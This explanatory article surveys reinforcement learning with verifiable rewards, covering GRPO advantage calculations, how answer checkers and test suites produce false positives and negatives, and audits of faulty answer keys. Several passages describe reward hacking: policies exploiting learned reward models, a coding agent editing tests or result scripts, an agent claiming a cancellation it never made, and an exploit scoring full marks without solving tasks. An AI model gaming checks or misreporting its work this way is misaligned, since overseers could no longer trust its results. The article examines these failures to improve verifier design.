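# Verifiable and approximate rewards for training language models: how verifiers are designed and where they fail

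## What is a verifiable reward, and how does it train a model?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The program may compare a final answer with an answer key, run code against a set of tests, or check a formal proof. Developers apply RLVR late in training, after the model has learned to predict text by training on a very large corpus, and they use it mostly to improve the model's mathematics, programming and other reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on RLVR.

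The method depends on the accuracy of the check. Many tasks have no exact check, so designers use approximations, such as how much a predicted box overlaps a labelled one, how closely a sequence of actions follows a recorded one, or another language model's assessment of the result. Checks that look exact also make mistakes, and the model is trained on the wrong verdicts as well as the correct ones.

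### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is in effect a rule for assigning probabilities to possible responses. A round of training starts with a prompt, such as a request for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20, an example from Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The policy writes several responses. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to its probabilities, so the responses differ, and some reach the correct answer, 77, while others don't.

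A verifier then assigns each response a reward. For the prime-number question, it needs only a few lines of code to find the boxed number in the response, compare it with the stored answer, and return 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Finally, an update algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make responses like the rewarded ones more probable and responses like the others less probable. The trainer moves on to other prompts and returns to earlier ones, sometimes hundreds of times.

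The policy gets only verdicts on its own attempts, never a worked solution, and these can be enough to train it. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, without first showing it human-written reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses to each, so the 10,400-step run required about 5.3 million verdicts, far more than anyone would pay people to give.

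### Why a program replaced the learned judge

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), deals with the cost of human judgment differently. People compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and this reward model's predictions serve as the reward. Lambert gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost as a task that suits RLHF. A good explanation is clear, complete and helpful, and we can't check for those qualities by comparing it with a stored answer.

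Arithmetic responses can be checked against a stored answer, and researchers had been training models on correctness for some time before the practice got its present name. Lambert traces it to methods such as STaR, which in 2022 used known answers to select a model's own chains of reasoning for further training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), a fully documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that returned 10 for a correct response and 0 for any other. About half of its roughly 30,000 prompts came from two sets of mathematics problems, and the rest were instructions with checkable constraints. Each kind of constraint had its own small checking function.

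The team originally planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards. "Verifiable" is a broader term because, as Lambert points out, a programming task can have many correct solutions and no single true answer, but tests can still check a solution.

Training with verifiable rewards produced modest gains in *Tülu 3*, mostly on tasks that had programmed checks. In the 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the average over the whole evaluation suite rose from 64.4 to 64.8. Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the programmed reward, but the results were noisier and worse on GSM8K than with the programmed reward alone.

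DeepSeek made the same choice on a much larger scale. Guo and colleagues gave two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for enclosing the reasoning in the required tags. They did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because a policy tends to exploit such a model's flaws in long training runs (reward hacking), and retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computation and complicates training.

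DeepSeek's developers had seen the first problem themselves. The preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports a training run against a reward model for helpfulness in which the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. This is evidence that a learned reward can fail to track ability. It is weaker evidence about the choice DeepSeek faced, because that reward model was not built to judge programs and the run included no comparison with a learned judge of correctness. The final DeepSeek-R1 still used learned rewards for general requests, which no rule could judge, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning.

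### From verdicts to an update

A reward of 1 is expected on an easy prompt, but on a hard one it marks a rare success worth learning from. Update algorithms therefore use a response's advantage, which is how much better it did than a baseline. *Tülu 3* uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which gets its baseline from a value model that learns to predict rewards and is typically about as large as the policy.

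*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It drops the value model and compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. (At that point the rewards still came from a learned reward model. GRPO and the programmed check have separate origins, and DeepSeek-R1 is where the combination became famous.) For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

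$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation.

If 2 of 8 responses are right, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right response gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The advantages sum to zero, so the two right responses together carry as much weight as the six wrong ones. The size of the reward doesn't affect the result. All eight advantages would be the same if a right response earned 10 instead of 1, or a wrong one earned −1 instead of 0.

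When there are only two possible rewards and the verifier accepts $k$ of the $G$ responses, the formula gives each accepted response $+\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and each rejected one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. A success or failure therefore counts for more the rarer it is among the $G$ responses.

GRPO then applies a response's advantage to every token in it. The update raises the probability of each token, given the text before it, if the advantage is positive and lowers that probability if the advantage is negative. Every step of the reasoning is therefore judged by the final answer, including a wrong step that happened not to affect the answer.

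Clipping and a penalty keep the changes small. If $\rho$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises the smaller of $\rho A$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A$. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a good response by more than a fifth doesn't increase this objective any further. The penalty is on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen earlier copy of it. Some later systems leave the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does so on the ground that a policy learning to reason at length has to move far from where it began.

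If all eight responses get the same reward, whether they all passed or all failed, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The computation used on those responses then doesn't change the policy, apart from any effect of the KL penalty, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. The all-passed case becomes more common as the policy improves. *DAPO* therefore samples extra prompts and discards every group whose responses are all right or all wrong. The AIME score rose from 42 to 50 when this filter was added as the last of several changes.

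Rewards with more than one part complicate this. Under DeepSeek's scheme, a group with no correct answer still has unequal rewards if some responses omit the tags, so training on that group teaches the model to use the tags.

### When the verdict is wrong

The intended reward is the score the designer would give if they could judge every response perfectly. The proxy reward is the score the verifier gives, and it is the only one the algorithm receives. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects.

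The designer has to decide what the reward is meant to measure. A response that reaches the correct answer, 77, through two mistakes that cancel out is right if only the final answer matters, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning.

Suppose that in the group of eight the verifier also accepts one of the six wrong responses. The group now has three rewards of 1, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. The wrong response gets +1.29 instead of −0.58. The table shows this error alongside the opposite one.

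| Verdicts on 8 responses, 2 of them right | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of accepted responses | Advantage of rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All verdicts correct | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One false positive | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One false negative | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |

The false positive gets the same advantage as the two correct responses and lowers theirs from 1.73 to 1.29. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the advantages but not their sign. The wrong response would then get +0.625.

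The effect is stronger on a prompt that the policy cannot solve at all. If the verifier correctly rejects all eight responses, they all get zero reward and provide no training signal. If it wrongly accepts one, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the group's entire training signal comes from the error. Similarly, if all eight responses to an easy prompt are right and the verifier rejects one for its notation, that one gets −2.65.

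A verifier's false positive rate is the share of wrong responses it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of correct responses it rejects. When the policy mostly fails, wrong responses can receive much of the reward even if the false positive rate is low. If 5 of 100 responses are correct, a verifier with a 5% false positive rate and no false negatives accepts those 5 and, on average, 4.75 of the 95 wrong ones, so almost half the reward goes to wrong responses.

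It also matters whether the verifier's errors follow a pattern. When errors are random, the wrongly rewarded responses share no feature that the policy could learn to reproduce. But if the verifier accepts any response that contains a certain phrase, the policy may learn to write that phrase. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, and they find that exploitability affects the outcome of training more than the error rate does.

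### Where the errors come in

Gupta and Joshi identify four points where errors enter the loop. The first is the reference, the stored answer or test suite against which the verifier compares a response. If whoever wrote the reference answer to the prime-number question counted 1 as a prime, the stored answer will be 78, and a verifier with no bugs will reject every correct response and reward 78. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, are wrong.

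Then the program has to find the answer in the response. For grade-school problems, *Tülu 3* took the last number in the response. If the correct answer is 77 and the response ends by noting that 77 is 7 × 11, this rule takes 11 as the answer and marks the response wrong. To avoid such errors, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its questions so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This makes the answer easy to extract but lets in a few false positives, because wrong values of a, b and c can have the right sum.

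Even when the reference answer is correct and the model's answer is extracted correctly, the checker itself can fail. Lambert gives an example of unit tests that check a function for the nth Fibonacci number at 0, 1 and 10, where the correct values are 0, 1 and 55. An incorrect function that returns its input when that is below 2, and 55 otherwise, passes all three tests. Language models used as checkers can fail in stranger ways. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon.

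The fourth point of entry appears when the policy can act on its surroundings as well as write text. A coding agent that can edit files may be able to edit the tests or the script that reports their result. The policy can then earn the reward by changing the reference, the extraction or the checker, even if all three were sound when training began.

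## Which tasks can a program check?

An exact check, such as the one for the sum of primes, has four requirements. People have to agree on what counts as success. The program must be able to detect success, either in the output or in the state the attempt leaves behind, such as the contents of a database. It has to accept every correct output, including ones its designer didn't think of. And checking has to take much less computation than solving, because training can require millions of checks.

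A program cannot check whether writing is good, because readers disagree about what good writing is. In the online textbook *What is RLVR?*, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable".

For agents, which act through software tools, success is often harder to observe than to define. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes verifiers automatically, starts by listing the evidence that will exist when the verifier runs. An agent can say it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, so the verifier relies on the database instead of the agent's account wherever the database shows what happened. If no evidence on the list could show whether the agent met a requirement, the verifier must declare that requirement unchecked. Some requirements don't appear in the task's wording. For example, company policy may require an agent to get the customer's confirmation before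 issuing a refund and to report back afterwards.

Recognising every correct output is hard even in programming. As Zhang and colleagues recount, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject a valid solution.

### Solving and checking

To factor 8,051 by trial division, we divide it by each prime in turn. The first 22 primes leave a remainder, and the 23rd, 83, goes in exactly 97 times. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97. The difference in work between finding the factors and checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. For the product of two 100-digit primes, trial division has to try more than 10⁹⁶ primes, while long multiplication needs about 10,000 products of single digits. Better methods shorten the search but still take far more computation than the multiplication.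 The checker must also reject 1 as a factor, since one that only multiplies would accept 1 × 8,051.

A sudoku is also easier to check than to solve. Someone solving a hard one may have to try digits and backtrack whenever two of them clash. A program can check the finished grid without a copy of the solution, by confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged.

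The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), also lists tasks without this gap. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers usually means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing your own. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

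A small change to the question can create or remove the gap between how hard an answer is to produce and how hard it is to check. It's easy to produce a number with exactly two large prime factors by picking two primes and multiplying them. A checker that sees only the product would have to factor it, which is much harder. If the response has to include the two primes, checking is easy. Similarly, in computer security, a program can confirm a reported hole by running the attack, but to confirm that software has no holes, it would have to rule out every possible attack.

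### Kinds of check, from strongest to weakest

Most tasks fail at least one of the four requirements, so designers use weaker checks for them. The table orders the common kinds of check by how much we know about a response after it passes.

| Kind of check | Example task | What acceptance leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| The output carries its own proof | Factor 8,051, or prove a theorem in a formal language | That the task as formalised is the one the designer meant |
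| Comparison with an answer key | Add up the primes below 20 | That the key is right and the reasoning valid |
| A finite set of tests | Write a function that sorts a list | That the function works on other inputs |
| Graded closeness to a label | Draw a box around the dog in a photograph | That the label is right and a near miss is good enough |
| A judging model with a reference answer | Explain in a sentence why a bridge collapsed | That the judge can tell when two wordings mean the same thing |
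| A judging model with criteria | Reply to a patient's question | That the judge applies the criteria correctly and that they cover everything important |
| No external reference | Answer an unlabelled question, using the model's own majority answer as the key | That the majority answer is true |

A program can check a factorisation using only the question. For a competition problem, it needs a stored answer that the policy can't see, which *Rethinking verifiability* calls privileged information. Someone has to supply that answer, so a program can't use a stored answer to check problems that nobody has solved.

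Even a formal proof can prove the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mathematical problems written for a proof checker, includes easier, solved variants of its open problems partly to catch such errors. If someone disproves a variant that mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong.

The checks further down the table cover more tasks. Rewarding answers by how close they are to a label has extended RLVR to reading text in images, counting and locating objects, which *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes as tasks with well-defined targets. Models used as judges can score tasks that have no exact checker. A single yes or no from a judge doesn't show which requirements a response met, so *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) has the judge use a checklist. A checklist can still omit something important. In *Reward Hacking in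 Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model when they scored with the list of criteria, but preferred the untrained model without it.

The order is not a ranking by error rate, because a careful judge can make fewer mistakes than a suite of three tests or a faulty answer key.

### A verifier for each theorem

Counterexamples are near the top of the table. The number 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, and anyone can check it without knowing how to find it. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026), Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues used this property to build a training set of 4,707 conjectures in algebra and real analysis, each with its own Python verifier.

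Removing one hypothesis at a time from 6,748 undergraduate theorems gave 18,262 candidate conjectures. Some of these could still be true, since the removed hypothesis may have been redundant, so a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, filtered the candidates, wrote a verifier for each and proposed a counterexample. Gemini's counterexample passed the verifier for 2,389 of the 4,707 conjectures kept. Some of the others may be true and therefore have no counterexample.

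According to one of the theorems, if none of a, b and ab is the square of a rational number, then every nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients that has √a + √b as a root has degree at least four. Without the condition on a, the values a = 1 and b = 2 are a counterexample, because 1 + √2 is a root of x² − 2x − 1, which has degree two. The policy has to write such values as a line of Python. The verifier then returns true or false for whether each remaining hypothesis holds and whether the conclusion fails. A typical check takes 132 milliseconds.

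Because a language model wrote the verifiers, one of the researchers audited 177 verdicts on answers from trained models. The researcher, who had graduate-level training in the relevant fields, judged each answer independently of the verifier and agreed with 173 of the verdicts (99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections).

The verifier wrongly accepted two of the four disputed answers and wrongly rejected the other two. One accepted answer satisfied the hypotheses but didn't make the conclusion fail, and the other contained a malformed field (a number system with division). The verifier rejected one answer because the prompt showed the policy `Matrix` while the verifier needed `sympy.Matrix`. The other rejected answer was that no counterexample existed, which was correct because the conjecture was still true without the missing hypothesis.

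Zouak and colleagues trace none of these errors to a faulty verifier. That is hard to accept for the answer that left the conclusion standing, because the verifier is supposed to test the conclusion. The audit also counts a rejection as correct if the mathematics was right and only the Python was wrong. For a designer who wants to reward mathematical ability, such rejections are false negatives. The annotator noted several but commented on only 9 of the 76 rejections, so we don't know how common they are. With 2 errors in a sample of only 101 acceptances, the true share of wrong acceptances could be as high as 7%.

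A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model initially solved 30% of the held-out conjectures. After imitation training and then reinforcement learning against these verifiers, it solved 46% or 49%, depending on how the researchers turned the verifier's output into a reward.

The simpler reward gave full marks whenever the conclusion failed, even if the answer broke one of the remaining hypotheses. In one run, 59% of the resulting model's answers made the conclusion fail, but only 50% were valid counterexamples. The more detailed reward gave partial credit for each hypothesis satisfied, so a wrong counterexample scored higher than saying that none existed. The model trained on it correctly classified only 33% of true theorems as true, compared with 66% for the simpler reward. Even with an accurate verifier, what the model learned depended on how the designers combined the verifier's outputs into one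 number.

### Are checkable tasks the ones AI masters?

Wei predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He calls this verifier's law and bases it on the gap between solving and checking. His conditions for verifiability resemble the ones above, but he adds that a checker should be able to handle many solutions at once and rank them by quality.

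Andrej Karpathy similarly argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that an AI system can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts, and get an automatic reward for each one. Older software automated work that programmers could specify step by step, such as bookkeeping, and Karpathy expects neural networks to automate work that we can verify. They have to learn other tasks through imitation or generalisation, so he expects them to improve more slowly at those.

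Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with stored answers, fit this prediction. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, and its successor Fable 5 reached 88%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announces a later model, reports 98%.

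Such scores can't show that checkability was the cause. Wei also cites the record of benchmarks to support his law, but he notes that virtually all the popular benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to check. We would need comparable measurements on tasks that are hard to check, where progress is hardest to measure.

Some tasks are easy to check but still difficult for models. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. It accepted only formal proofs, so a program could check every submission. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other models solved none. These results are consistent with verifier's law, which covers only tasks that are possible to solve. But this restriction makes the law hard to refute, since we can explain any failure by saying the problem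 is still too hard.

These failures may not last. In October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer describe in *On mass-produced math* (2026). In November an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, as djbinder recounts in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026).

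However, the October results don't fit a narrow version of the law. Only 21% were counterexamples, and 42% came with a complete machine-checkable proof. Most of the others were arguments in ordinary mathematical prose, which a program can't check exactly. The model could therefore do more than produce outputs with an exact check, either because it generalised or because it was trained with other rewards.

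Karpathy has since put more weight on what AI companies choose to train on. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, an account of his later views, gives the example of chess, which GPT-4 played much better than GPT-3.5 because of what it was trained on. According to this account, he expects AI to automate everything eventually, with verifiability mainly determining which tasks are automated first.

The law is better supported for the proxy reward than for the intended one. Karpathy's verifiable tasks include the time people spend watching videos, which a system can learn to increase whether or not people are glad they watched. Zhang and colleagues cite a more extreme case, an exploit that scored 100% on three agent benchmarks without solving any task.

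### Making a task checkable

Designers can do some of the checking work in advance. Wei gives the examples of answer keys and test suites, which take effort to prepare but make every later check easy. Other methods change the task and leave out part of the original.

A program can check work done on a computer if the work takes place in a simulated environment whose final state the program can inspect. *UI-Mate* (2026), a system for training agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every verifier to reject the starting state and accept a finished state that the task's generator can reach. A verifier can meet both conditions and still be too lenient. If the task is to move a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, a verifier that only checks for a meeting on Thursday will also accept a calendar that has it on both days. *UI-Mate* therefore has a separate stage that stress-tests and repairs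 the verifiers. Even a repaired verifier can't check anything the simulation leaves out, such as whether a colleague is free on Thursday.

A designer can also start from the answer and build the problem around it. Multiplying out (x − 3)(x + 5) gives x² + 2x − 15, so the designer already knows that the policy should find the roots 3 and −5. *Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026), a method for building agent tasks, plants values in the task and has the verifier check for them, typically to within 0.0001. This restricts training to problems that someone can construct backwards, which excludes most questions whose answers we don't already have. The planted answer also may not be the only right one. If a designer hides one error in a set of accounts, an agent that reports a real error the designer overlooked gets no reward.

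Research mathematics usually requires proofs, which take a lot of work to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses problems whose answer is a number, formula or other explicit object. One of its 113 problems is to find an exact formula for an integral whose value is about 1.77425. The verifier evaluates the formula and compares the result with a reference value to as many as 20 digits. For other problems, it checks whether a construction beats the best published one, or whether an object that nobody has found before has all the required properties.

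The numerical check on the formulas does not require a proof. Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence, but Wang and colleagues regard an accepted formula as a conjecture until someone proves it. A response could also pass the check by including the stored digits or calculating the integral numerically. To prevent this, they show the policy no more than five significant figures and use a language model to screen for forbidden operations. The check therefore depends partly on that model's judgment, even though the numerical comparison is exact.

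Adamczewski and Bloom object that most open problems can't take this form because they call for a proof of a general statement. If the requested object doesn't exist, no response can succeed, and another benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable. Formal proofs avoid both difficulties, since a model can also prove that the conjecture is false. However, a correct argument gets no reward if the model can't formalise it.

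The simplest method is to fix the format of the answer. In the counterexample project, each prompt included a line describing the Python object that the verifier expected, and Zouak and colleagues consider these lines essential for the training to work. But a correct answer in any other form then earns no reward, as happened when the policy wrote `Matrix` without the prefix. A fixed format also leaves the reasoning unchecked.

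## How does a program compare an answer with the key, and how often is it wrong?

Fixing the format reduces the number of ways to write a correct answer, but rarely to one. A typical checker therefore extracts the final answer from the response, cleans up the text, and compares it with the key in up to three ways: as text, as a number within some tolerance, and as a mathematical expression. It accepts the answer as soon as one comparison succeeds.

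### From response to verdict

To make extraction easy, prompts often tell the model to put its final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command in LaTeX, the typesetting language models usually use for mathematics. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, instead looked for the answer between the phrases "Final answer is" and "I hope it is correct", so it found no answer in a response that ended with "he has \boxed{5} cars". According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), switching to a new checker, Math-Verify, raised the scores of 3,751 models by an average of 4.66 percentage points on 1,324 hard problems. The scores of DeepSeek's models almost tripled because those models usually box their answers. Math-Verify also improved the steps after extraction, so extraction may not explain the whole gain, but Gupta and Joshi cite evidence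 that extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

Normalisation cleans up the text by removing differences that have no mathematical meaning, such as extra spaces, but someone has to think of each difference in advance. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) found that two configurations of Math-Verify accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected it with a full stop at the end. Units are harder to handle, because a rule that deletes them accepts 18.8 when the key is 18.8° but also accepts 3 minutes when the key is 3 hours. If the rule keeps units, it rejects 180 minutes for the same key, an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

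Comparing strings is fast, but it treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. If the strings differ, the checker computes both values and compares them as numbers. It needs a tolerance, because 0.333333 isn't exactly 1/3. A relative tolerance of 0.0001 allows a difference of up to 0.01% of the key, so 85.71 passes when the key is 600/7 (about 85.7143). But sometimes the key is the rounded number. One problem asks how long two people need to finish a job together if one would take 12 days alone and the other 14. The exact answer is 84/13, or about 6.4615 days, and the key is 6.46. The difference is 0.024% of the key, which is over the 0.01% limit, so the checker rejects the exact answer.

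For answers that contain variables, the checker converts the response and the key into expressions for a computer algebra program such as SymPy, which can establish that (1 − p²)/3 equals (−p² + 1)/3. Comparisons of sets and intervals often fail. If the key is the interval (−∞, −5) and the response is k < −5, the program has to recognise that both describe the same numbers. The checker may also need to see the question, which many checkers never receive. For example, the order of −6, −8 and −10 matters if they are coordinates but not if they are a list of solutions, and (1, 2) can be either a point or an interval.

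Checkers differ in which of these steps they include, and users may not notice. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library has a reward function that compares answers symbolically if the user has installed Math-Verify. Otherwise, it strips whitespace and compares strings. The same training script can therefore give the same answer different rewards on two computers.

### Testing checkers with rewritten answers

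Xin measured such differences by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a line break. Any rejection of a rewritten answer is therefore an error, and nobody has to judge it by hand. Rewrites that change the value, such as adding 1, reveal wrong acceptances in the same way. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Xin generated 2,000 of the answers artificially because existing collections had too few sets and intervals. With 43 kinds of rewrite and four checker configurations, the audit produced 307,420 verdicts.

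The table covers only the rewrites that preserve the meaning and that the checker is supposed to handle.

| Checker | Rewrites | Share that got a verdict | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from the DeepSeekMath project | 28,570 | 100% | 95.2% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify reading LaTeX (its default) | 31,266 | 100% | 79.9% |
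| Math-Verify reading plain expressions | 22,953 | 100% | 53.8% |

The last two rows are both Math-Verify with different settings, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. The string normaliser leads partly because its score leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, which it isn't meant to handle. It rejected all 2,696 rewrites of those kinds, and counting them would lower its acceptance to about 87%, level with the cascade. If the artificial answers are left out, the normaliser also loses its lead, accepting 87.8% against the cascade's 88.3%, but the two Math-Verify settings remain far apart at 84.1% and 57.5%.

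Whitespace and punctuation, such as a final full stop or line break, caused 93.0% of the default Math-Verify setting's failures. This share depends on the mix of rewrites tested, half of which (15,704) were of this kind. The checker rejected rewritten sets about as often (37.5%, compared with 37.2% for whitespace and punctuation), but sets made up only 2% of the test. Xin acknowledges that models don't produce these variants in the same proportions, so the audit doesn't measure how many correct responses a checker rejects in training. Earlier accounts attributed failures to the difficulty of parsing LaTeX, but the audit identified errors that are easy to fix, such as those caused by a final full stop, which one line of code can remove.

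The audit also found wrong acceptances. The cascade accepts an answer $a$ for a key $k$ if

$$\frac{|a-k|}{|k|} \le 0.0001.$$

If the key is 1,000, the answer 1,001 has a relative error of 1/1,000 = 0.001, ten times the limit, so the cascade rejects it. If the key is 10,000, the answer 10,001 has a relative error of exactly 0.0001 and passes. For a key of 250,000, any answer within 25 passes. In the audit, the cascade rejected every off-by-one answer when the key was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. Its overall false positive rate on these answers, 16.0%, is therefore the share whose key was 10,000 or more. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer. A fixed tolerance of 0.0001 would also reject 10,001 for a key of 10,000, but it would accept 0.0001 for a key of 0.00002, even though that answer is five times the key.

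The cascade never rejected a correct rewrite, but it crashed without returning a verdict on 12.7% of the rewrites, including every set and every unreduced fraction, because it couldn't parse the answer. If the training code turns a missing verdict into a reward of 0, a crash has the same effect on the policy as a rejection. An audit still has to count the two separately, because otherwise a checker that crashed on every input would have a false positive rate of 0% and appear to have caught every wrong answer. Crashes and rejections also need different fixes. The cascade needs a parser that can read more answers, while Math-Verify returned a verdict every time and needs to reject fewer correct answers.

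### Correct answers among the rejections

Rewrites show which forms a checker rejects, but we need real responses to find out how often models use those forms. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of about 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 of the responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other language models then compared each rejected answer with the key, and Xu and colleagues counted it as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were correct. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found one mistake.

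The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, but correcting for a known error rate requires the false negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects. With four responses to each problem, there were about a million responses, so Prime Verifier accepted at most about 770,000. If all of those were correct, it rejected about 10% of the correct responses, which gives an estimated lower limit for the false negative rate. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar rate of 10.4%, with no false positives, for a rule-based checker on a set of 500 MATH problems.

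Answers written in natural language caused the most errors. For example, the checker rejected "odd" when the key was "Any odd number of participants". Differences in formatting and notation were the next most common cause.

Xu and colleagues also examined how these rejections affect training. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models with GRPO on 5,000 hard problems, and Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of the responses. Early in training, it marked every response wrong for half of the prompts, while the language-model judges did so for only 35%. GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward, so about 15% of the prompts gave no training signal even though the policy had solved them at least once.

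Their fix, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers Prime Verifier rejects, and it adds 6% to the training time. TinyV raised the two policies' average scores from 51.8% to 54.5% and from 57.2% to 60.0%. Most of the improvement came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark of 250 questions that the researchers assembled from cases where Prime Verifier fails. Scores there rose by 10.0 and 6.4 points, while the average over the three older benchmarks rose by only 0.2 and 1.6 points. The researchers also chose training problems on which Prime Verifier made such errors, so the benefit on an ordinary set of problems is probably smaller. TinyV can also accept wrong answers that Prime Verifier correctly rejected, and Gupta and Joshi note that its false positive rate is unreported.

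A designer could instead avoid questions whose answers are hard to check. Xu and colleagues trained the general-purpose Qwen model on 5,000 problems with simple answers, and it scored 53.0% on HardVerify-Math. It scored 58.6% when trained instead on the hard-to-check problems with the faulty checker. The two sets of problems differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that avoiding hard-to-check questions hurts performance.

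### When the key is wrong

A perfect comparison still gives the wrong reward if the key is wrong, as when whoever wrote the prime-number key counted 1 as a prime. Experts make such errors too. FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was corrected in June 2026. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) gives the total as 350 problems, so 42% contained errors.

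Physics benchmarks have similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, recruited physicists to find the causes of 308 apparent errors by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol on six benchmarks. They traced 194 to a faulty question or key, 95 to the grader, and only 19 to the model. Some of the faulty questions had no single answer, such as one that asked for an energy without fixing a convention that changes the value by a factor of four. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, the physicists found 86 of 202 questions faulty. The true number may be higher, because they reviewed only the questions that the model failed on every attempt.

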